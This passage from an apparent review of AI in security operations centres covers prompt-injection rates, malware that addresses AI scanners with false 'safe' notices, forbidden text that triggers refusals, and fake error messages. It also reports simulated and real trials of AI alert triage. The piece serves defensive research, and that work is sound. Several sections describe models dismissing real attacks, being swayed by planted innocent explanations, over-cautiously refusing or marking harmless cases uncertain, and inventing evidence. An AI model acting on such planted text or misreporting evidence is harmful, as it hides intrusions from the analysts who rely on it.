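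| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted setting | None in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an attacker that adapts | 7.03% per attempt, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | None |
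| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks typed directly into a chat | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | Instructions hidden in content an agent reads | 2.94% to 3.77% |

A single model's score can range from zero to 78.6% depending on the setting and the number of attempts. Opus 4.8 has a worse coding figure than its predecessor, most likely because it faced a different attacker, so the table is not a reliable ranking. The GPT-5.6 results are the most relevant to logs because log text always reaches a model indirectly. Against the Sol version, hidden instructions succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones.

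Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic released its successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

But the same system card also reports that, in a broad behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. False claims of authority were the strongest attack on log labelling in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. The audit did not involve planted log text, so this is only weak evidence that a model can improve on a general benchmark without improving against the attack that matters most to a SOC.

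These tests mostly measure whether planted text can divert an agent from its task. Like Tenet's attack through Sentry, a log attack can succeed without doing that, since the model only has to reach the wrong verdict. Until somebody repeats the log experiments with a current model, the published rates are a rough guide at best.

Hiding an intrusion is in one respect harder than stealing data, because the intruder has to hide every trace that would alert an analyst, while a thief needs only one successful injection. Suppose an intrusion leaves ten log entries and the model judges each separately. If the verdicts were independent, an attack that hides 68% of entries would hide all ten only about 2% of the time. Real verdicts are not independent, since the same wording would probably work on similar entries, so the true figure is probably higher. A summary also covers many entries at once, so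 one planted entry may affect what the analyst reads about all of them, which is another reason to worry more about summaries than about labels.

### Artificial logs and real SOCs

Pandey and Bhujang point out that artificial logs lack the quirks of real ones. Logging software often cuts off long fields or rewrites unusual characters, which could destroy the planted text or, less probably, make it more effective. Neither experiment let the attacker see a verdict and try again, which would presumably raise the success rate. But a real SOC also has alarms that do not depend on the model, and planted text does not affect most of them.

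Wider research has the same weakness. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of AI that filters, ranks, groups or explains alerts. It found persistent gaps in testing against attackers and under real working conditions, and only a small share of the studies came from working SOCs. It recommends that evaluations of generative tools report their resistance to prompt injection.

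Ndichu and colleagues also cite a measurement from one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a model that correctly closes harmless alerts would close about 10,000 of them for every real attack. A manager who checked a random 1% of closed alerts would have a 1% chance of catching any given attack the model wrongly closed. An attacker who gets an alert suppressed therefore has a good chance of staying unnoticed, unless the SOC checks closed alerts in a more targeted way.

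### Malware that addresses the AI analyst

Malware analysts face the same problem as SOCs, because the attacker writes the file that the model must judge. There are real cases as well as experiments, and Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described the first public one. Somebody in the Netherlands had anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The program, which its author seems to have named Skynet, contained an order for any AI model reading it to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware.

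Check Point Research gave the file to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the order and continued their analysis. Direct orders also failed in the log experiment. The program was half-finished, and Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point, a security vendor, told The Stack that it was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication". The researchers predicted that more and better attempts would follow.

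A malicious package on npm imitated a popular code-checking plug-in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach*, the package included a sentence that had no function in the program and assured any AI reader that the code was legitimate. Software from Koi, a security vendor, flagged the package. Koi advertises the ability to catch code that tries to manipulate how it is analyzed, so the case also served as publicity.

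In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs websites and small programs for its customers, found that some scripts on its service, written to disguise internet traffic, contained thousands of lines of notices to AI auditors, in several languages, saying that the scripts were safe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) then tested this tactic on 100 scripts the company already knew were malicious or abusive, using seven models and 18,400 requests.

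A modest number of such notices cut the weakest model's recall from 90% to 67%. Repeating the notices many times backfired, because most models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud, and one then caught 91% of the scripts. Some of the strongest models returned garbled answers or refusals when a script contained a very large number of notices. An automated system that waits for a clear verdict before blocking might let such a script through.

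Cloudflare also reports that the notices lowered recall most when they made up a tiny share of a script, with the average across the models falling from about 67% to 53%. Part of that drop probably came from script size, because the notices could make up a tiny share mainly in very large scripts, where the models already did badly. Recall was close to 100% for small scripts and between 12% and 18% for the largest, which contained a little malicious code among a great deal of harmless code. Surrounding malicious code with harmless code was therefore much more effective than adding notices.

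Cloudflare recommends deleting a script's comments before the model reads it. This hides nothing the script does, because comments do not affect how a program runs. A SOC cannot do the same with its logs, because the text an attacker might use for instructions is also a record of what the attacker did.

### Getting the model to refuse

Other malware authors now try to stop the model from giving any verdict, rather than asking it for a clean one. In June 2026 David Cohen of JFrog, which sells tools for checking software packages, examined a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm. Cohen (2026) reports in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the file opened with text resembling material that AI companies' safety filters block. If a filter stopped the model there, the malicious code below would go unanalysed.

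Cohen gave the same file to several models in different setups, and whether the trick worked depended on the filter. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setup. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to identify the malicious code when the filter cut off its answer.

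So Claude models, which do well in tests of resistance to prompt injection, did worst here. Resisting injected instructions and avoiding unnecessary refusals are separate abilities, so a buyer would have to test both. Anthropic acknowledges in its September system card that the filters on the general version of its model, Fable 5.1, will still block some harmless cybersecurity requests, and it plans to offer vetted organisations a less restricted version.

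Ordinary code can handle refusals. Cohen advises treating a refusal as an unfinished check and sending the file to another kind of scanner or to a person. If a company's software instead treats a missing answer as a pass, the attack works no matter how good the model is. JFrog did not report how many companies make that mistake.

The same month, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security vendor SentinelOne, found the trick in spyware for Apple computers. Check Point had called the first attempt amateurish a year earlier. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) attributes the spyware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake messages imitating notices an AI analysis system might produce when it runs out of memory or disk space or its access expires. They seem designed to make the model abandon its work. The messages resemble the forged structure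 in the log experiment, but SentinelLABS did not report testing whether they work.

Conventional detection does not process such messages as instructions. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a similar header in malware called Hades. The header could derail a system that asks a language model first, but it does not evade pattern matching or checks on a program's behaviour. Cohen notes that signs unrelated to the model revealed the Shai-Hulud sample, such as a package that ran code on installation when it should have contained only descriptions of data types. The planted text can itself count as evidence, since legitimate software rarely contains messages designed to stop an analyst.

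Conventional tools can also miss malware. A month after somebody uploaded the Mac spyware to VirusTotal, none of the site's conventional scanning engines detected it. Apple's built-in protection recognised the file, but only by its exact fingerprint, which changes if the attacker alters the program at all.

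## A detection system in which fixed rules limit the model

The log experiments tested a model on its own. In a working SOC, how much an attacker gains by misleading the model also depends on the software around it and on which of its verdicts take effect automatically. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured a whole detection system. Canale names no employer or university but published the code, prompts and result files.

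### A simulated company and a limit of ten false positives a day

Outsiders cannot study a large company's security logs, and real logs rarely come with a complete list of the attacks in them. Canale therefore built a simulator, modelled on the systems Google has publicly described. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 internal services running on 166 machines. Its 35 kinds of log record about 415,000 events a day. Because the simulator plants the attacks, it records exactly which events belong to each attack.

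The simulator generates 26 types of attack. In one, an account connects from Zurich and, 40 minutes later, from São Paulo. In another, an employee uses emergency access when there is no emergency. In others, an attacker copies whole database tables or opens a command shell inside a running service. The simulator also generates legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers repairing an outage. Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before tuning the detection rules and ten afterwards, to see how the system would handle attacks it had not been prepared for.

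The main measure is the share of attacks a system finds while raising no more than ten false positives a day. The limit is there because analysts' time runs out long before computing power does. A set of 29 simple rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day, and within the limit it found none.

A method called *fusion* did much better by combining weak signs about the same person, device or service. Each sign has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and it raises the current risk *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Two signs of weight 0.5 bring the risk to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. Signs from rules that fire often count for less, because the software divides a sign's weight by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times its rule fires in a day. A sign from a rule that fires 90 times a day keeps a tenth of its weight. The risk halves every six hours if nothing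 new happens. Fusion found 49% of the attacks within the limit, without a language model.

### Fewer false positives and fewer attacks

Canale then put a language model between fusion and the analysts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the employee's role, usual hours and on-call status. It labeled the alert malicious, benign or in need of review, and gave a confidence score. If the label was "benign" with at least 70% confidence, the system closed the alert.

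The test used two Google models, the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 4. Over a day and a half, the simulator launched 73 attacks.

| | Fusion alone | With Flash-Lite | With Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attacks with at least one alert left for analysts | 39 | 22 | 27 |
| Detected attacks lost | – | 17 (44%) | 12 (31%) |
| Share of remaining alerts that concerned an attack | 57% | 88% | 88% |

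Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks without any alert, so nobody in the SOC would have looked at those attacks.

The usual statistics would not have revealed the loss. With Flash-Lite, the analysts' queue shrank from 114 alerts to 33, and 29 of the 33 concerned real attacks, so a manager would conclude that the model was working well. The number of closed alerts, a natural measure of time saved, also goes up whenever the model closes an alert about a real attack.

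Counting only the attack alerts that the model closes is better but can still mislead, because one attack often produces several alerts and analysts lose it only if the model closes all of them. Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack, and 12 attacks were lost. In the better design described below, it closed 109 of 395 such alerts and no attacks were lost, because each still had an open alert. Canale therefore counts lost attacks.

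GPT-4.1, which is not a Google model, also dismissed attacks when it was tested on recorded rather than simulated data. Researchers at Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University replayed four days of logs from a test network through real monitoring software (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*). They tried five common ways of having GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. The model often closed an alert because a search returned nothing, although it may have searched in the wrong place. Asking it to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one of the methods, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and reversed 79 right ones.

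The researchers then built a system in which one copy of the model proposes a verdict, another argues against it without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a third decides. The system can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

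Tsegai and colleagues counted individual alerts, and all 225 of their attack alerts came from a single campaign, so even the weaker methods may have left analysts enough alerts to notice it. The best system missed only seven alerts, or 3.1%, but these included all three for one stage of the attack. The stricter standard is also an instruction that a model applies, so an attacker's text might weaken it, and the researchers did not test that.

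A model can also be too cautious. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a small experiment in which GPT-5-mini was the best of the models at recognising attacks but marked every harmless case as uncertain, so people would have had to check all of those cases themselves.

### An attacker who sees the verdict and tries again

Canale's instructions told the model to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. To test this, Canale ran the same simulated attacks with and without text that resembled orders to the model, planted in fields that an attacker can write, such as the name of a program. In the harshest version, every such field in the attack's events contained planted text. Flash-Lite closed one attack because of the text, but kept three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of it.

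The next test used an adaptive attacker, a second language model that wrote text for the fields the attacker controls, received only the verdict, and tried again if the alert stayed open. The last row of the table adds a stricter rule that let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below 0.9.

| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed with no planted text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
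| Of the rest, closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| After four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| After eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |
| After the last attempt, with the stricter rule | 30% | 8% |

The percentages are based on only 27 attacks for Flash-Lite and 24 for Gemini 4, so the 8% is two attacks. But the difference from the previous test is clear. The successful text contained no instructions, only a plausible innocent explanation for the activity, much like the false claims of authority that worked best in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment.

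This limits how much it helps to tell a model to treat every field as data. That advice helps against instructions written into a field, and both models largely followed it. But an explanation is data, and the model has to weigh it. Engineers do use emergency access during outages, so a model that ignored every stated reason would raise more false positives.

A system can resist a false explanation by checking it against a record that the attacker cannot write. Whatever reason the user types, one of Canale's ordinary rules flags any emergency access unless the on-call system paged someone in the previous hour. An intruder could still wait for a real outage, but could not avoid the flag by making one up.

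The test told the attacker whether an alert had been closed, which intruders do not normally learn from a SOC. They might infer it when nobody interrupts them, or practise on their own copy of the product, as Khan did with Cline's bot. But the test also limited the attacker to Flash-Lite itself and at most eight attempts. More than 80% of attempts backfired, with the target model calling the activity malicious, so an intruder who experimented inside a victim's network would probably attract attention.

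### Rules that act before the model

Canale's recommended system still uses a model, but ordinary code decides which alerts it may close. It handles an alert as follows:

1. Rare and severe signs, such as an attempt to load code into the core of the operating system, go straight to analysts.
2. The remaining signs go through an improved form of fusion. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more then goes to analysts without the model seeing it.
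3. Gemini 4 reads the other alerts and can close one only by judging it benign with at least 90% confidence.
4. Analysts receive everything that the model does not close.

Canale ran this system on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks. The detection stage raised 17.8 false positives a day and found 127 of the attacks, or 61%. Of those, 102 reached analysts whatever the model answered, and the other 25 depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 cut the false positives to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 25.

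Losing none of 25 attacks is compatible with a true loss rate of about 11%. After fixing the design, Canale generated three fresh periods, in which Gemini 4 lost four of the 23 attacks it decided. The system kept 57% of all attacks, again with 5.8 false positives a day. Over both sets, the model lost four of 48 attacks. Gemini 4 sometimes gives different answers to the same alert, so repeating the test could produce a different count.

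Under the on/off test, a model that may close alerts enlarges the attack surface, because an explanation that would have no effect with the model off can now hide an attack. The fixed rules limit this increase, since about four in five of the detected attacks reached a person regardless of the model. Only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model included a field the attacker could write. The model closed one of these with no planted text when Canale scored it again. In two of the other seven, the adaptive attacker persuaded Gemini 4 to close an alert, but neither attack was hidden because each had another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks are too few to be reassuring, as an attacker with a true success rate of a third could still fail in all of them.

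The confidence rule works only if the model states lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Canale also tried replacing Gemini 4 with a small open model trained on labelled alerts from other simulated periods. This model stated 90% confidence in every answer, because all its training examples did, so the rule never stopped it and it lost 15 of the 25 attacks. A version trained for twice as long lost none but left 10.2 false positives a day. The confidence stated by Google's models was not very informative either. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25, Flash-Lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

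Some vendors rely heavily on this figure. *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, an August 2026 post by the security company CrowdStrike, presents a specially trained model that the company sells as a way to automate more triage safely, because it closes more harmless alerts at high confidence. This claim and Canale's results can both be true, since different training may well produce more accurate confidence figures, but a buyer cannot tell from the figure alone whether it is accurate.

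Training can also make a model close too many alerts. Canale trained the model further with rewards for correct verdicts, then tested it on alerts from attack types missing from the training data. Before this extra training, the model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts. Six separate runs of the extra training produced models that wrongly closed between 43% and 86%. The rewards may be the cause, because they favoured closing an alert whenever the model put the chance of a real attack below 40%, but Canale could not confirm this.

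In one test, the study let the model isolate suspected accounts or devices without waiting for a person, as well as sort alerts. This system contained 17 attacks, with a median time of 8.9 minutes. Analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32, with a median of 28.7 minutes. The automatic version needed six human reviews a day, compared with 76 for the analysts, but two of its 16 daily actions affected legitimate work.

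### How much better detection contributed

The recommended system differs from the simple one in both its detection stage and its rules, but the detection stage made a much larger difference. The simple system considered each person, device or service separately. The recommended one also passes 40% of a sign's weight to any directly linked person, device or service, such as from a laptop to its owner. Canale also gave its rules exceptions for activity known to be harmless, as a working SOC would.

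In one of the three periods, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when it followed simple fusion and 67% when it followed the improved version, with 3.3 false positives a day both times. The links between people and machines explain part of the gain. For attacks that left traces in two or more parts of the company's systems, removing the links cut the share found within the limit from 81% to 62%.

The restrictions on the model added much less. With the improved detection stage and no restrictions, Gemini 4 lost four of the 127 attacks. The confidence and risk rule recovered all four but added 2.5 false positives a day. Sending high-risk alerts to analysts before the model saw them cut calls to the model by 19% but changed no outcome, since the rule would already have stopped the model from closing them. In the simple system, the same rule recovered only six of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite lost.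 So rules of this kind cannot make up for weak detection, but they are still worth having because they hold even if the model is worse than expected or an attacker has found a way to mislead it.

In Canale's figures, the improved detection stage ranked almost all the attacks it found above its false positives. Without a model, analysts who read down that ranking and stopped when false positives reached ten a day would have kept about 61% of the attacks in the first three periods and 57% in the fresh ones, the same shares that the system kept with Gemini 4. The model therefore found no additional attacks, and its measurable benefit was about four fewer false positives a day.

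That comparison slightly favors the version without a model, because it sets the cut-off with hindsight. In a separate test, Canale fixed the cut-off on some simulated periods and applied it unchanged to others. The detection stage still found as many attacks, but its false positives averaged 11 a day and exceeded ten in four of seven periods. A model gives a team some margin when the number of false positives varies like this. Two days of Gemini 4 cost about $2.

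### Unfamiliar attacks and real logs

The 61% combines two different results. The system found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types Canale considered when tuning the rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types written afterwards. Gemini 4 changed neither figure. A triage model cannot catch an attack that never raised an alert, so a better model at that stage would not fix this.

Some of the gap is easy to close once somebody notices it. None of the systems that stayed within the limit could detect bulk copying that left traces in only one log. After Canale added a record of how much each user normally reads from each table at each hour, the system caught 29 of 39 such attacks with no extra false positives. But Canale wrote that check after seeing the failures, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would detect unfamiliar attacks.

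The simulated company is also easier to defend than a real one. Every system keeps logs, and the records that link people to their devices are complete unless an experiment removes them. The employees behave far more alike than real people do. The simulator launches about 49 attacks a day against 200 employees, so most alerts concern real attacks, whereas almost all the alerts a real SOC receives are harmless. The company is also small, and when Canale multiplied its people and traffic by ten, one of the stronger systems found only 32% of attacks within the limit, down from 62%.

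Results on real logs were much weaker. Canale ran the detection methods, without the language model, on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had attacked the network. Only one method found any of that activity while raising fewer than 100 false positives a day, and it did so with a single alert, which covered 19 of the 169 recorded attacks. The laboratory's data contained only one kind of log, so the software had nothing to link it to. On detailed records from a single computer in an American military research exercise, the best method found all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false positives a day. None of the methods found any of them within the limit of ten false positives a day.

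## Microsoft's trial of an AI agent for reported phishing emails

Microsoft ran a randomised trial of one of its own products, an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. The trial tested how people behave when a model gives them verdicts, which simulations cannot show. It is the strongest evidence so far that a model can help a SOC.

Large companies can receive thousands of phishing reports a week. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of them are about harmless messages. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent reads each report first, closes those it judges harmless and leaves the rest open for an analyst.

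### How the trial worked

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, had 167 professional analysts from outside the company each sort 25 emails as malicious or harmless. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which experts had judged malicious. For each email, analysts could open a folder with a screenshot, the message text, its links and disarmed attachments. Analysts earned more for speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email counted four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless one.

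The trial randomly assigned each analyst to one of three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group received their emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had judged malicious first. The remaining 59, called the blind group, received emails in the same order as the second group but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

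The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch. To make a wrong "harmless" verdict, Bono relabelled a malicious email as harmless and attached the agent's explanation for a similar genuine message. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 notice got the explanation for a real one. Each analyst's queue had 20 "harmless" verdicts and five "malicious" ones, with one wrong verdict of each kind. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew these error rates.

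An agent with this record catches four out of five malicious emails, close to the rate Microsoft measures internally on larger samples. The planted errors therefore represent normal use better than the perfect score of 11 out of 11, which is compatible with a true recall of about 76%.

### Faster and more accurate triage

The trial's main measure was the number of malicious emails that analysts correctly identified per minute. When the agent closed everything it judged harmless, analysts found 6.5 times as many per minute as the control group. The paper labels its timings as seconds, but the totals only make sense in minutes. If they are minutes, an analyst working by hand found a malicious email about every 25 minutes, and an analyst with the agent found one about every four minutes.

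Bono measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of emails labelled malicious that are malicious. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so a high score requires both to be high. F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93, which Bono reports as a 77% improvement after adjusting for the analysts' experience. The table compares the control group with analysts helped by an agent that is always right, and with analysts helped by an agent with 80% precision and recall, as in the queues with planted errors.

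| | No agent | Agent always right | Agent 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Malicious emails found per minute, compared with no agent | – | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |

These are large gains even in the last column. The control group's precision was 42%, so most of the emails it marked as malicious were harmless, and each of those would have made further work for somebody. Bono suggests that some organisations may have decided that reviewing reported emails achieved too little to justify using scarce staff. In those organisations, nobody would read the reports without the agent, so even an imperfect agent would be a clear improvement.

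The gains are mostly in time and precision. With an 80% accurate agent, analysts found no more malicious emails than they did without it, and possibly fewer, because they could confirm only what the agent passed on. The agent flagged 80% of the malicious emails and analysts confirmed 88% of those, or 70% of the total. After the adjustment for experience, recall was four percentage points below the control group's. Because this difference was not statistically significant, Bono treats it as no difference and concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. But the reported figures imply a 95% range from about 15 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss.

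Malicious emails found per minute is also a poor guide to what an agent misses, because an email the agent wrongly closes takes none of the analyst's time and, by the paper's formula, does not lower the score. An agent that missed half of all malicious emails could still score well if the emails it flagged were malicious. The measure depends on how common malicious emails are, too. If they made up 30% of reports instead of 12%, the gain would fall to between 2.0 and 2.6 times.

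About four fifths of the gain in speed came from hiding the emails that the agent judged harmless, and the rest came from showing analysts its verdicts and explanations. Bono worked out this split from the blind group, which benefited from the agent's sorting without seeing its verdicts. When analysts who saw the verdicts and explanations went through all 25 emails, they finished only 11% sooner than the control group, and that difference could have been due to chance.

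Microsoft overstated the result in its marketing. In *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, Pinkston (2025) announced the agent's general release and wrote that it had "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts", but omitted the qualifier "per analyst minute". The control group found 79% of the malicious emails, so nobody could have found 6.5 times as many.

### What analysts did with a wrong verdict

When a planted error made the agent call a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email, compared with 17% of the control group. With one such email per queue, that is about 26 of 56 analysts, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group.

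| The email and the agent's verdict | Error by analysts who saw the verdict | Error by the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrongly called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |

The two large differences both concern emails that the agent called harmless, and these are the verdicts that matter for suppression. Analysts tended to agree with them, which helped when the agent was right and hurt when it was wrong. They did not follow its "malicious" verdicts in the same way, since the small differences in the other two rows could be chance. They also spent about 53% longer on each malicious email than the control group did. Bono concludes that analysts do not automatically accept the agent's malicious verdicts, and the figures support that.

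Researchers knew about this kind of error before language models existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises work that separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that both occur in aviation with ordinary automated systems. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

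Analysts can over-rely on an agent in this way without being lazy. They knew that 95% of the "harmless" verdicts were right, and their pay depended partly on speed, so agreeing was sensible for any single email. But the control group's result shows that most of them would have caught the planted error if they had judged the email themselves.

Some of the difference may come from the order of the emails rather than the agent's verdict. Analysts with the agent always saw the mislabelled email after the five flagged ones, among a long run of harmless messages, whereas the control group saw its emails in random order. The blind group's error rates could have separated the two effects, but the paper does not give them.

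### Why Microsoft closes these emails without review

Bono takes the over-reliance as an argument for automation. If analysts usually agree with a "harmless" verdict, having them read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection, so the agent might as well close them. Microsoft's product already works this way.

Based on the trial's results, automatically closing the emails an agent calls harmless would miss roughly 11 more malicious emails out of every 100 than having analysts review them. An agent with 80% recall would flag 80 of the 100 and call 20 harmless. Analysts would confirm about 70 of the flagged emails. If they also reviewed the emails the agent called harmless, they would catch about 11 more, for a total of 81, which is about what the control group caught without an agent.

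At the trial's pace, and with 12% of reports malicious, an analyst would have to read roughly 70 emails over two hours to find each extra malicious email. Bono's argument is strong for a SOC that is short of people, but weaker for an organisation where one successful phishing email could be disastrous. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on costs that the trial did not measure.

The same 46% also weakens the usual reassurance about products in which a person reviews the AI's decisions. Analysts would miss only about 3 of the agent's 20 missed emails if they checked them independently, but about 9 if they could see its verdict. An organisation that adds human review to an AI tool and assumes its reviewers will be as careful as before is likely to overestimate its protection.

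Reviewers can still be a safeguard if they do not see the agent's verdict first. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on a machine when they must decide before seeing its answer. A SOC could return a sample of closed emails to the queue without labels. The control group's performance suggests that analysts would catch about 83% of the agent's misses in that sample. The SOC would also learn how often its agent is wrong.

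### What Microsoft did not test

No attacker tried to deceive the agent in this trial. Bono introduced the errors and took their explanations from other emails. If an attacker fooled the agent, the agent would write an explanation for that specific email, which would probably be more convincing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models which classify ordinary phishing well lose accuracy when emails are rewritten to mislead them or contain planted instructions. Most of the prompt injection that Sublime sees in real mail is meant to produce a benign verdict, which in this system closes the case. Employees reported every email in this queue as suspicious, so wrongly clearing one also discards a correct warning.

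No one in the trial worked with the shortened queue that Microsoft recommends. The analysts sorted all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated the result by replacing their answers with the agent's on the emails it had labelled harmless. This is a reasonable method, but analysts who received only flagged emails might behave differently.

The control group may also have been weaker than a company's own staff, because its members came from outside Microsoft and judged mail sent to Microsoft employees without knowing which suppliers or newsletters were normal there. The trial compared the agent only with no sorting, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit required a language model. An older kind of classifier that hid harmless emails would also have saved time, perhaps nearly as much. In Canale's simulation, a good ranking left analysts with the same share of attacks whether or not it used a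 language model.

Microsoft has since extended the agent beyond email. According to Microsoft's documentation, a preview version handles some alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, and resolves those it classifies as false alarms. The trial tested none of these alerts, some of which rely on commands that an intruder may have typed. Administrators can choose which types of alert the agent handles, or pause it. The agent records its reasoning for every alert, including those it closes, so reviewers can look for errors afterwards.

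Microsoft says that St. Luke's University Health Network saves nearly 200 hours a month because the agent handles thousands of false phishing alerts. The hours saved don't measure the agent's accuracy, because they also rise when it wrongly closes a malicious email, as in Canale's simulation.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study of Dropzone

Another randomised study reached a similar conclusion about speed. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, had 148 people with varying SOC experience investigate two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud and the other about a series of failed logins. One group worked manually with ordinary tools, and the other used an AI investigation product from Dropzone. The AI group finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

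Sources report different accuracy gains. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports an improvement of 22% to 29%. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, improvements of about 13% and 5%. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* describes the larger figures as accuracy "in identifying required actions", so they may measure only one part of the task.

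The study also found that the AI group's work declined less as people tired. The completeness of its investigations fell by 16% between the two alerts, compared with 29% in the manual group. This is an advantage in a job with long shifts, although two alerts are a short test of fatigue.

Somebody had already passed both alerts on for human investigation, so the study does not cover the decision that most concerns an attacker, whether an alert reaches a person at all. Virtualization Review takes the two groups' equal confidence, about 3.6 out of 4, as a sign that the AI group did not rely too much on the tool, but this is weak evidence because over-reliance appears when the tool is wrong, and the published accounts mention no planted errors. Of the AI users, 94% said that their view of AI had improved, and in the experiment with 2,784 people, those with a good opinion of AI made fewer corrections.

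Dropzone is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance and supported the project. The Alliance says that its own staff analysed the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content.

### An AI companion in a university's SOC

The two trials were short and used prepared cases. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary work. Two doctoral students spent about 14 months as analysts in a large university's SOC, where they built an AI companion and then offered it to their colleagues. The researchers had no product to sell, but they were judging their own tool.

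When an analyst gives the companion an alert, it queries the SOC's logs and outside services and drafts a report. It runs on the university's own machines and can use only a fixed list of read-only tools. It cannot close an alert or change any system, so a planted instruction could at worst produce a misleading report. Between late April and July 2026, six of the more experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts.

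Analysts reused at least some of the draft text in 91% of their reports. They kept the companion's verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%, so they often used its evidence but made their own decision. The companion's verdict was uncertain for 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert about one kind of connection. The analysts knew, from context the companion lacked, that such connections are normal on a campus where students run their own devices.

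The companion and the analyst reached opposite verdicts in seven cases, and each time the companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of the seven a clear error by the companion. The alert had linked to a description of some malware as background, and the companion reported that malware as if it were on the university's computer. They regard the other six as matters of judgement, including four that concerned traffic the firewall had already blocked.

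The companion also once named a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in the alert or in any tool's results. Nothing in the draft showed that the address was invented, and the analyst found out by asking where it had come from.

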